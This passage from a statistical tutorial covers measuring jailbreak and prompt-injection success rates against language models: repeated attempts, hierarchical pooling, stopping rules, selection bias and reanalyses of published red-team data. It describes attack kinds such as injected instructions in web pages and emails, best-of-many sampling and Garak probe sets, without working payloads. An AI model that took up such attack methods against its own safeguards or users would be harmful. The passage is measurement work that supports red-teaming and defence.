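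Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Gelman and colleagues consider exact equality between groups unrealistic and care more about getting the direction of a difference wrong. That seems right for most attack families, but several weak families may all fail almost every time against a well-defended model, which is close to the case Ogle and colleagues simulated.

The two sets of simulations also cover different conditions. Small true differences, as among the eight schools, lead to strong pooling, which suppresses most false alarms. Pooling is weak in the worked dataset, where each family's own data get 80% of the weight and the formula reduces z-scores by only about 11%. Red-team data are also often unbalanced, with many attempts on popular attacks and a few on new ones. Ogle and colleagues simulated normally distributed measurements rather than successes and failures,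 but their warning probably still applies.

Despite its title, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its argument depends on the true effects following the analyst's prior, as they did in the first simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. A hierarchical model is meant to meet this condition by estimating the distribution of effects from the data, but six attack families provide little information about it. A team that wants to identify the most effective attack can still report each family's probability of ranking first, then focus further attempts on the leading candidates.

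## Success over repeated attempts, and attacks that never succeeded

The rates so far describe a single attempt, but an attacker who fails can often try again. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is then a more useful figure. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $\theta$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-\theta)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-\theta)^k$$

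An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. The one-attempt rate and the $k$-attempt rate are different estimands. The one-attempt rate is more relevant when a failure would expose the attacker, and the $k$-attempt rate is more relevant when the attacker can easily retry.

### One response against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed success over repeated attempts with success on a single attempt. Huang and colleagues had reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B-chat, against 31% for GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to the request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's settings. It drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful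 of the 392 to send to the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps, and only one response to the final suffix went to the judge.

If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 responses will succeed about 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues say this is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A fairer test would take 392 of the suffixes GCG produced while running and count a request as successful if any of them worked.

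Their own experiment shows where the advantage came from. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Raising a request's chance of success per response from zero to 2% barely changes the average, but gives that request a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 responses. Lowering another request's chance from 60% to 50% has almost no effect on that share, because 49 responses will almost certainly still include a success.

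To test how far retrying alone would go, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unaltered requests from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B-chat and drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported a 31% success rate on this model for one attempt with unaltered requests. The best of their 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable.

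The 83% is also weak evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 is. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and judge errors accumulate over 50 responses. The figure is more useful as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a new jailbreak's success over $k$ attempts show that it beats $k$ plain repetitions of the request.

### Why the average rate is not enough

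If every attack family had the same success rate, the one-attempt rate would determine the $k$-attempt rate. When families differ, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts with a randomly chosen family is the average of $1-(1-\theta)^k$ over the population of families, where $\theta$ is a family's success rate. For $k>1$, this curve flattens as $\theta$ rises, so families with high rates raise the average less than families with low rates reduce it. The average is therefore lower than the result of putting the mean success rate into the formula.

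The Beta(1,4) population from the worked dataset has the density $4(1-\theta)^3$, which makes the calculation short:

$$E\big[(1-\theta)^k\big]=\int_0^1 4(1-\theta)^{3+k}\,d\theta=\frac{4}{4+k}$$

The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is therefore $1-4/(4+k)$. For ten attempts this is 71%, compared with 89% if every attempt had a 20% chance of succeeding.

The worked dataset allows a direct check. If a family had $y$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that $k$ of those attempts, picked at random, include a success is

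$$1-\binom{n-y}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Averaged over the six families, the direct estimate for $k=10$ is 72%. Putting the raw rates into $1-(1-\theta)^k$ gives 68%, because the same flattening biases the result downward when the rates are noisy. For family B, with one success in 20 attempts, the direct estimate is 50% and the raw-rate estimate is 40%.

Anyone reporting success in $k$ attempts has to specify what the attacker repeats. The ten attempts here are ten different prompts from one family. If family F consisted of ten prompts that always work and ten that never do, an attacker who kept retrying one randomly chosen prompt would have a 50% chance of success regardless of the number of attempts, while one who wrote a new prompt each time would almost certainly succeed within ten.

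Switching families also raises the chance of at least one success. If the six raw rates are taken as true, that chance is 77% for one attempt with each family, compared with 58% for six attempts with a single family picked at random.

### Published series for recent models

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* gives the success rate against that model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

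According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the security company Gray Swan ran this benchmark using public-competition attacks that had worked on several models. The 4.7% rate therefore applies to unusually strong attacks.

The three published figures are almost exactly what we would see if 37% of the test cases never failed and the other 63% failed on 7.5% of attempts. The share of cases that failed at least once would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, and further attempts would not raise it. A Beta distribution matched to the figures for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% after 100, well above the reported value, and close to 99% after 1,000. Three numbers cannot establish that any test case is immune, but they show that two populations with similar results up to ten attempts can differ widely by 100.

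Newer cards contain similar series, and the table compares several of them with what we would expect if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model and test | Attempts | Success per attempt | At least one success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
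| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 200 | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, extended thinking | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Opus 5, coding, with thinking | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 67% |

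The rate per attempt is for the first attempt, except in the last row, where it is the average over all 200 attempts. Every reported $k$-attempt rate is below the rate calculated by assuming independent attempts, as we would expect if some test cases are much harder to break than others.

The Opus 5 card reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success, which together show how concentrated the successes were. In tests where the model operated a computer's graphical interface, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14.

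The two measures can also rank systems differently. In the same tests, 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded with thinking on and 6.21% with it off, but the attacker broke seven scenarios with thinking and nine without. For Claude Mythos 5 in coding, adding a safeguard that scans incoming data lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but readers could not have seen that the measures disagreed if the table had reported only one of them.

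### Attackers that learn

The coding and graphical-interface tests in the two Anthropic cards used Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks with search, reinforcement learning and human insights. When an attacker learns from failures, later attempts depend on earlier ones, and the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply. Suppose the chance of success is 1% on the first attempt and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, reaching 10% on the tenth. The chance of at least one success in the ten attempts is then 43%, compared with 10% if the chance per attempt had stayed at 1%.

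Learning raises the $k$-attempt success rate above the rate expected from independent attempts, and differences between targets lower it. A published series reflects both effects, which could cancel, so even an exact match to the independent curve would not show that the attempts were independent.

With an adaptive attacker, it is safer to treat the whole search as one trial that succeeds or fails within its budget. The sample size is then the number of searches. Opus 5's coding result is 13 successes in 40 searches (Wilson interval 20% to 48%), and its graphical-interface result is 1 in 14 (1% to 31%). Giving each search more attempts would change the quantity being estimated without narrowing the interval. A hierarchical model can pool search outcomes across kinds of scenario, as it pools single attempts across families.

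The result still depends on the attacker. For the coding test, Gray Swan's tool had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before it attacked Opus 5. Anthropic calls the conditions deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the target's exact setup and risk detection with repeated attempts. But an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

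### No successes in 20 attempts

Family A in the worked dataset never succeeded, and a report might be tempted to call the target immune to it. Twenty failures rule out only fairly high success rates. If the true rate is $\theta$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an exact 95% upper bound:

$$\theta_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 20 attempts it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%.

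The Bayesian version uses the Beta(1,4) population as its prior. After 20 failures, the posterior is Beta(1,24), and 95% of it lies below $1-0.05^{1/24}$, or 11.7%. The prior has the same effect as four additional failures. (The 0–14% interval given earlier for family A has a higher upper limit because it leaves 2.5% of the posterior above that limit instead of 5%.) The prior helps much less when the target is stricter. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 straight failures with the exact bound and 295 with this prior.

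Both bounds assume that attempts are independent and that the judge detects every real success. If the judge detects only 90% of real successes, the exact bound rises from 13.9% to about 15.5%.

Clustering can make such a bound far too low, even in a large test. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, Opus 5 resisted all ten attempts in each of 129 browser environments. If we treat the 1,290 attempts as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate. But for a claim about new environments, the sample size is only 129, and the upper bound on the share of environments where an attack would succeed within ten attempts is 2.3%.

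Neither bound applies if the attacker improves. Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had no failures in the graphical-interface test, even over 200 attempts, and Anthropic then planned stronger attacks. In the same kind of test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking reached 78.6% within 200 attempts. The change of model may explain part of the difference, but a bound calculated from Opus 4.5's results would have been far too low for Opus 4.6.

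### Forecasting the next hundred attempts

Under the Beta(1,24) posterior, the chance that family A would succeed at least once in 100 further attempts is $1-24/124$, or about 81%. This chance is high even though the upper bound on the success rate is 11.7%, because a rate of only 2% or 3% would probably produce a success within 100 attempts.

That forecast depends heavily on the prior. Beta(0.1,0.4) also has a mean of 20%, but it puts most families close to 0% or 100%. Under this prior, 20 failures are strong evidence that family A is one of the near-zero families, and the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is only about 16%.

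A team that had tested only family A could not tell which of these priors is better, but the other five families help. Under Beta(0.1,0.4), about 59% of families would have no successes in 20 attempts, but only one of the six in the worked dataset had none. The six results are about 120 times as probable under Beta(1,4) as under Beta(0.1,0.4), so the data clearly favour the higher forecast.

But six families are too few to show whether some can never succeed against this target. Suppose that 10% of all attack families can never succeed and the rest follow Beta(1,4). The six results are almost as probable under this mixture as under Beta(1,4) alone (the ratio is 0.89). Under the mixture, however, family A's 20 failures imply a 40% chance that it can never succeed, and the forecast chance of at least one success in its next 100 attempts drops from 81% to 48%. The team should therefore report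 both forecasts or run more attempts on family A.

### Tests of extrapolation

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested forecasts of this kind on mathematics and science problems. Their model is a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, so it can represent a benchmark on which some tasks are nearly impossible and others easy. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most probable, and they choose the number of Beta components using a standard criterion that penalises complexity.

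Tironi and colleagues used 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded responses per task. They gave the method five or ten responses per task, used it to forecast results for up to 60, and compared the forecasts with estimates from all 80. They scored two quantities, the chance that all $k$ responses are correct and the chance that at least one is. They averaged the second quantity over every number of responses from one to $k$.

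With five responses per task and $k=60$, using each task's raw rate gave average errors of 12.9 and 14.8 percentage points on two collections of competition mathematics. The mixture reduced these to 4.8 and 6.6. On a set of 3,600 graduate-level science questions, it reduced the error from 13.7 points to 1.4. A single Beta distribution was enough for every fit on the science questions, so the gain came from pooling the tasks rather than from the more flexible shape. For the at-least-one measure alone, the one relevant to red teams, the mixture cut the average error from 5.1 points to 2.9 with ten responses per task.

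The mixture loses this advantage once a task has at least $k$ recorded responses, which is enough to count successes directly. In that case, the formula with binomial coefficients was more accurate on every collection. With 30 tasks and five responses per task, the mixture's intervals contained the reference value for all 20 models tested, but they were 25 to 30 points wide.

All of these tasks were reasoning problems. Attacks on a well-defended model mostly have success rates near zero, where small errors in the fitted shape most affect a long forecast. The statistical model also assumes that repeated responses to a task are independent once its success rate is fixed, which an adaptive attacker would violate.

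Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tested how well a simple model can predict a single outcome. They gave each pair of AI system and benchmark a Beta prior with the weight of two observations and a mean taken from public evaluation data, then updated it with up to 31 outcomes. They used 79 pairs, with eight random splits of each, and scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The score fell from 0.253 with no outcomes to 0.174 with 31 (lower is better).

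The choice of prior mean made little difference by then. After $n$ outcomes, the gap between two prior means shrinks to $2/(n+2)$ of its original size, so prior means of 10% and 90% give predictions less than five percentage points apart after 31 outcomes. Over the whole test, a fixed prior mean of 50% did slightly better than the means from public data. A stronger prior, worth 32 observations, did worse and still had a Brier score of 0.192 after 31 outcomes.

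A prior that matters little for predicting the next attempt can still largely determine the predicted chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once over many attempts. If all 31 attempts failed, the same two priors, with means of 10% and 90%, give predicted chances of success on the next attempt of 0.6% and 5.5%. For at least one success in the next 100 attempts, the chances are about 25% and 92%.

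### Stopping at the first success

Many red teams move on once an attack works. Suppose a team draws families from the Beta(1,4) population and tries each one up to ten times, stopping at the first success. The same data then support several very different percentages:

| Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| True average rate per attempt | 20% |
| Total successes divided by total attempts | 13% |
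| Average of each family's own rate | 35% |
| Share of families with at least one success | 71% |

Dividing total successes by total attempts gives a figure that is too low, because testing stops early for strong families, which therefore contribute few attempts, while weak families get all ten. Averaging the families' own rates gives a figure that is too high, because a family that succeeds on its first attempt counts as 100%. Only the last row is unaffected by the stopping rule, since attempts after the first success could not change it.

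A Bayesian model can recover the rate per attempt without correcting for the stopping rule. A family that fails twice and then succeeds contributes the factor $\theta(1-\theta)^2$ to the likelihood whether the team planned three attempts or planned to stop at the first success. Either way, its posterior is Beta(2,6), with a mean of 25%. But a confidence interval depends on what would have happened in other repetitions of the study, so it changes with the plan.

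The Bayesian calculation works only if the team records every attempt, including those on families that never succeeded, and if the decision to stop depends only on recorded results. If the file contains just a yes or no for each family after up to ten attempts, the model has to use $1-(1-\theta)^{10}$ as the probability of a yes and $(1-\theta)^{10}$ as the probability of a no. It can still estimate $\theta$, but much less precisely.

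Competitions add further distortions. Gray Swan (2025) describes a month-long challenge with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours. Success rates per chat ran from 1.47% to 6.49%, although participants broke all the models many times on all the behaviours. The overall leaderboard ranked people by the number of unique breaks, so participants had little reason to break the same model on the same behaviour again. That would tend to lower the rate per chat, especially for the models that were easiest to break. The organisers also added two models late, after participants had had time to practise. The rates are a useful record of the competition, but they do not estimate how often a fixed set of attacks would succeed.

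### Attacks chosen because they worked

Selecting attacks by their results distorts estimates even when the team records every attempt. If six attack families all have a true success rate of 20% and the team tries each 20 times, the highest observed rate will average about 32% by luck alone. Partial pooling corrects for this if the model includes all six families. If the analyst receives only the best family's results, the model has nothing to pool them with, and the analyst can't tell from the data that the other five existed.

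Retrying the chosen attacks removes the bias from luck, but these attacks will still be stronger than average. Suppose a team draws attacks whose success rates follow a Beta(1,4) distribution and keeps only those that work on the first try. The kept attacks have a first-try success rate of 100% by construction, but on average they would succeed on 33% of new attempts, the mean of the Beta(2,4) posterior. That figure is right for the kept attacks but overestimates the average for the original population, which is 20%.

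Some benchmarks are deliberately built from successful attacks. The newer Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card contains 1,130 attacks that its builders selected because they worked on several models. Its rates measure how often an attacker who already has proven attacks would succeed, which may well be the right estimand for a widely used product.

The selection can still be unfair to particular models. Anthropic warns that the benchmark's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the rest, because participants in the competition had developed attacks against that model. Attacks tuned on one model tend to overstate its weakness relative to models that nobody had attacked yet. More attempts or a more elaborate statistical model would not fix this. A fair comparison would need attacks developed without access to any of the models compared, or with equal effort against each.

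## Reanalyses of benchmark and attack data with hierarchical models

Most published reanalyses of this kind use capability tests, which measure how well a model answers questions or completes tasks. Of four recent works, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used attack data. HiBayES, the framework from Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, and *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), used only capability tests.

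### Attacks grouped by similar text

Llewellyn and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, wanted to correct for near-duplicate prompts without having to know the groups in advance. They took four attack sets from Garak, an open-source scanner that probes language models for security weaknesses:

- Control codes: the prompts try to get the model to output raw terminal codes, which can disrupt software that processes the response.
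- Repetition: the prompts ask the model to repeat a word forever, to see whether it starts producing other text.
- Translation: the prompts hide an instruction inside a translation task.
- JavaScript: the prompts ask for code, and the attack succeeds if the code uses a package that does not exist.

Two models with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia and Mamba, received each prompt 25 times. Garak scored the responses with simple checks, such as searching for particular strings. Many of the prompts are nearly identical. For example, a large group in the control-code set asks the model to decode something as raw bytes, and only the characters to decode differ.

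The statistical model works in six steps:

1. A small language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. The program draws a number of clusters, $S$, from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
3. It merges the most similar prompts until $S$ clusters remain.
4. It gives all prompts in cluster $k$ the same success rate $p_k$, with a flat prior, and draws a value of $p_k$ from the posterior.
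5. It averages the clusters' rates, giving each cluster equal weight.
6. It repeats this 10,000 times and gives each draw a weight proportional to how probable the observed counts are under that clustering.

For prompt $i$ in cluster $k$, with $x_i$ successes in 25 responses, the model is

$$x_i\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(25,\,p_k),\qquad p_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,1),\qquad \bar p=\frac1S\sum_{k=1}^{S}p_k$$

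The weights in step 6 let the results influence the number of clusters. If similar texts have very different success rates, the data support a larger $S$, which splits those texts into separate clusters.

To test the model, Llewellyn and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the prompts and predicted their results from the rest. The model's mean absolute error was 4% to 73% lower than that of versions that ignored clusters, and its log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the hidden results) was 20 to 450 points higher. There were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as independent samples, which they define as the number of clusters.

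Here are the estimated success rates, with the printed intervals in brackets. The last column comes from a version that used human labels for the clusters.

| Attack set, target | Plain average | Inferred clusters | Human-labelled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes, Mamba | 31% (22–40) | 26% (24–28) | 20% (20–20) |
| Control codes, Pythia | 21% (13–28) | 24% (24–24) | 23% (23–24) |
| Repetition, Mamba | 59% (54–65) | 58% (56–60) | 59% (58–59) |
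| Repetition, Pythia | 70% (65–75) | 67% (64–69) | 70% (68–72) |
| Translation, Mamba | 41% (36–46) | 43% (39–46) | 46% (45–46) |
| Translation, Pythia | 40% (35–45) | 42% (41–43) | 41% (41–42) |
| JavaScript, Mamba | 4% (2–6) | 5% (4–5) | 5% (4–6) |
| JavaScript, Pythia | 4% (3–6) | 5% (4–5) | 5% (4–5) |

The choice of method matters most for control codes. By the plain average, Mamba is 10 points more vulnerable than Pythia. With inferred clusters the gap is 2 points, and with human labels Mamba is 3 points less vulnerable.

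### How much the clusters improved the predictions

The largest gains came from the control-code set, where the versions without clusters were a weak baseline. They predicted nearly the same success rate for every hidden prompt, although the prompts differ greatly. A forecast that gives every count from 0 to 25 the same probability scores $-\ln 26$, or −3.26, per prompt, which totals −189 for the 58 prompts in this set.

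| Log score, control codes | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all prompts | −566 | −428 |
| Every count equally likely | −189 | −189 |
| Inferred clusters, embeddings | −133 | −203 |
| Inferred clusters, shared words | −97 | −142 |
| Human-labelled clusters | −115 | −195 |

On Mamba, the uninformed forecast would have achieved most of the embedding version's gain, and on Pythia it would have beaten that version. This is probably because the model uses a single rate for each cluster. If two prompts have similar text but only one works, the model makes a confident prediction that is wrong for at least one of them.

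A fairer comparison would have been a Beta-binomial model without clusters, in which each prompt has its own rate drawn from an estimated population. That would have shown how much text similarity adds once prompts can have different rates. The test also used the human labels to spread each known cluster across the splits, so it measured predictions for new prompts of familiar kinds, not for new kinds of attack.

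On control codes, a version of the model that grouped prompts by their shared words, giving rare words more weight, had a better log score and a lower error on both targets than the version that used human labels. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that a rigid division into clusters works badly when it is unclear which prompts are independent. The labels may also have captured a prompt's topic, while success depended on its wording. A red team that sorts its prompts into families by topic could have the same problem.

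### What the cluster model estimates

The model pools completely within clusters and not at all between them, although its name includes "hierarchical". Each cluster has its own flat $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ prior, so a high success rate in one cluster has no effect on the estimate for another. Partial pooling would require replacing these priors with a population distribution for the $p_k$, estimated from the data.

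Flat priors also have a larger combined effect when there are many of them, because each one is equivalent to adding one success and one failure. In the version where every prompt was its own cluster, a prompt with one success in 25 responses would have an estimated rate of $2/27$, or 7.4%, instead of 4%. This effect raised the estimate for the JavaScript attacks from 4% to 7% on both targets. The clustered estimate is 5%, probably because fewer clusters mean fewer added successes. The effect is negligible on a benchmark with success rates near 50%, but it can nearly double the estimated rate for attacks that rarely work.

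Weighting clusters equally changes the estimand. Suppose one cluster contains nine prompts that each succeed half the time, and another contains a single prompt that never succeeds. The average over prompts is 45%, and the average over clusters is 25%. The cluster average is better if the nine prompts are accidental copies. But if the team wrote nine versions of a trick because attackers use it most, the prompt average is closer to what the team wants to know. Part of the difference between the table's columns therefore comes from estimating a different quantity, not from correcting an error.

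### Why the intervals became narrower

Llewellyn's printed intervals are narrower than the plain ones in all 16 comparisons (four attack sets, two targets and two measures of text similarity). They should be wider if the prompts contain fewer independent samples than they seem to.

The formula for the average explains much of this. For a given clustering, its posterior variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p\mid x,S)=\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\mathrm{Var}(p_k\mid x,S)$$

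This includes the uncertainty about each observed cluster's rate but not the differences between clusters, which determine how far a new set of clusters might differ from the old one.

If we treat the six attack families in the worked dataset as known clusters and apply the same model, the average is 22.7%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 29%. That is about as wide as the earlier interval for the six families tested (13% to 27%) and far narrower than the one for families in general (1% to 39%). With ten times as many attempts and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 18% to 22%, even though the team would still have tested only six families.

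The plain interval of 22% to 40% for control codes on Mamba allows for new prompts, because it is calculated from the variation among the prompts' success rates. With 58 prompts, its width implies a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points in those rates. But the calculation wrongly assumes that the 58 prompts are independent. If they amounted to only ten clusters whose success rates varied as much, the margin of error for new clusters would be about 25 points, compared with 9 for the plain interval and 2 for the clustered one.

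However, fixed clusters cannot fully explain why the intervals are so narrow. One of the comparison models assumes the same success rate for every prompt. Its printed interval for control codes on Mamba is 0.31 to 0.31, but with 58 prompts and 25 responses each, it should be about 0.29 to 0.33. An interval that rounds to 0.31 at both ends would require around 33,000 responses. The printed ranges may therefore not be 95% intervals for the success rate.

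The sampling method could also make the clustered intervals too narrow. With 58 prompts, the prior puts most of its probability on 20 to 40 clusters, and only about one draw in 10,000 has 12 or fewer. If the data strongly favour a small number of clusters, a few draws will carry nearly all the weight and vary too little.

The evidence that near-duplicate prompts distort attack success rates is convincing, and the text-based grouping is useful when a team has no labels. The intervals need more work before anyone uses them to decide whether one target is safer than another.

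### Many attacks from a few instructions

Feffer and colleagues used a mixed model (a model with random effects) to study how the instructions given to red-teamers affect the results. They took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. The levels could range, for example, from physical harm in general to a particular method of causing death.

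An attacking model used each set to write 100 prompts, which an automated method then refined against each of five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another model judged the responses. The least and most detailed descriptions of harm led to more successes than the intermediate ones. Short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples did better than those without, while instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that didn't.

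The finding about level of detail has better support than those about length, examples and definitions. Feffer and colleagues varied the level of detail within every original text and every kind of harm, which gives 15 separate comparisons of the three levels. But length, examples and definitions are properties of the original texts, and there are only five texts, which also differ in many other ways. No statistical model can reliably identify which of the three properties made the difference from so few texts, however many attacks each text generates. A repeat of the experiment with a frontier model as attacker and target found the same patterns, but that does not make up for the small number of texts.

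To learn how much instructions matter in general, researchers could treat each text as a group and estimate the spread between groups, but they would need more than five texts to get a useful estimate. Tironi and colleagues propose the same approach for prompt templates.

### HiBayES and its three examples

Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES for data with several levels, such as repeated answers to questions within subject areas. Its basic model puts the log-odds of success for each area $j$ in a common normal distribution:

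$$y_j\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\sim\mathrm{Normal}(\mu,\sigma),\qquad \sigma\sim\mathrm{HalfNormal}(0.1)$$

In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated success rates were 47% on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83% to 85%). An average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES estimates an overall rate midway between the two areas, with an interval wide enough to span both. As with Llewellyn's clusters, this is a different estimand from the average over all questions, and a simple average of the two rates would give nearly the same central value.

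Luettgau and colleagues argue that a conventional t-test handles these data badly because it needs equal numbers of questions in the two areas. Only the paired t-test they chose has that requirement. The two areas contain different questions, so the natural choice is an unpaired comparison, which works with unequal numbers and also finds a large difference (about 25 standard errors).

The second example adds GPT-4o and splits each area into two benchmarks. The hierarchical model and the t-tests both show that GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The intervals were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53% on DS-1000, and 75% to 78% and 80% to 83% on BoolQ.

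Luettgau and colleagues write that the conventional error bars in these examples are narrower than the model's and therefore overconfident. But the conventional bars show one standard error on each side, while the model's show 95% intervals, which would be almost twice as wide even if the uncertainty were the same. A conventional 95% interval runs from 44% to 50% for the coding questions and from 83% to 85% for the reasoning questions. With so much data, the hierarchical model hardly changes the result for either area.

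The third example is closer to red-team data. It covers GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Four AI models each made about ten attempts per task, and some were run at several levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model that gives similar tasks the same success rate cannot produce this pattern. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a Beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate and the average rate depends on the AI model, the difficulty and the reasoning effort. It fitted much better by WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. More reasoning effort raised success for o3-mini at all three difficulty levels, and for o1 on all but the hard tasks.

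The estimated effects are better evidence that reasoning helps than the model comparison is. The "null" model left out reasoning effort and also used the binomial distribution, so when it does worse than the Beta-binomial model, either difference or both could be the cause.

### Fewer than 20 data points

Luettgau and colleagues state that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which would make it attractive for red-teaming. Their examples do not test this claim, because the first two have at least 257 responses per benchmark and the third has 11,650 in total, with at least 789 for each model. They also do not compare estimates from a small sample with a known answer. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues and the tests by Tironi and colleagues are better evidence on small samples.

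The prior in the first two examples would be a poor choice for small red-team data. A half-normal with a scale of 0.1 gives a 95% probability that $\sigma$ is below 0.2, which amounts to assuming that groups are nearly alike. The coding and reasoning results differ by about 1.8 on the log-odds scale, far more than is likely under this prior, but thousands of responses outweighed it.

Twenty attempts per family are too few to outweigh this prior. If we apply it to the worked dataset and hold the overall rate at 20%, all six estimates fall between about 19% and 21%. Family F succeeded in half of its attempts, but its estimate would be 21%, compared with 44% under the Beta(1,4) population. An analyst who copied the example's settings would conclude that the most dangerous family was about average.

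The problem comes from the prior, which the framework lets users set themselves. The GAIA example used a scale of 0.5 for differences between tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), which describes a later tool from the same institute, used an exponential prior with a mean of 1 for the spread between questions, allowing much larger differences.

The HiBayES software reads log files from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool, and fits the models by MCMC. According to its *Getting Started* guide, the software checks $\hat R$ and divergences and can plot what the priors imply before the fit. An analyst who converted that plot to success rates would see the problem with the 0.1 scale. The guide describes the package as a work in progress and tells users to expect bugs.

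### Overlapping intervals

HiBayES compares two systems by their 95% intervals. The systems count as different if the intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. Partial overlap is inconclusive. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes another Bayesian method for evaluations, also recommends declaring a difference only when intervals do not overlap.

This rule misses real differences. Suppose two independent estimates have the same standard error $s$. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are $2\times1.96\,s=3.92\,s$ apart. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2\,s$, so the rule requires a gap of $3.92/\sqrt2=2.77$ standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. This is equivalent to testing at the 0.6% significance level instead of 5%.

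Families C and F from the worked dataset had 3 and 10 successes in 20 attempts each. With flat priors, their intervals are 5% to 36% and 30% to 70%, which overlap, so the result is inconclusive by this rule. The posterior of the difference, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing two models, is more conclusive here. Family F has the higher rate with about 99% probability, and the difference is between about 5 and 57 percentage points with 95% probability. In a hierarchical model, this posterior also accounts for any correlation between the two estimates, which separate intervals leave out.

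The equivalence rule is more dangerous because small samples make it easier to satisfy. Suppose one target fails in 40 of 200 attempts, with an interval of 15% to 26%, and another fails in one of five, with an interval of 4% to 64%. The first interval lies inside the second, so the targets count as equally safe under the rule, even though the second target's true rate could be 60%. The chance that the two rates are within 5 points of each other is only about one in four.

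To claim equivalence, an analyst needs to choose in advance a margin within which a difference would not matter. The analyst can then calculate the probability that the difference falls inside that margin. Pilditch takes a similar approach to test whether stopping an evaluation early changes its results. The analysis pairs each question's scores from the full and shortened runs, then compares an interval for their difference with a region of practical equivalence.

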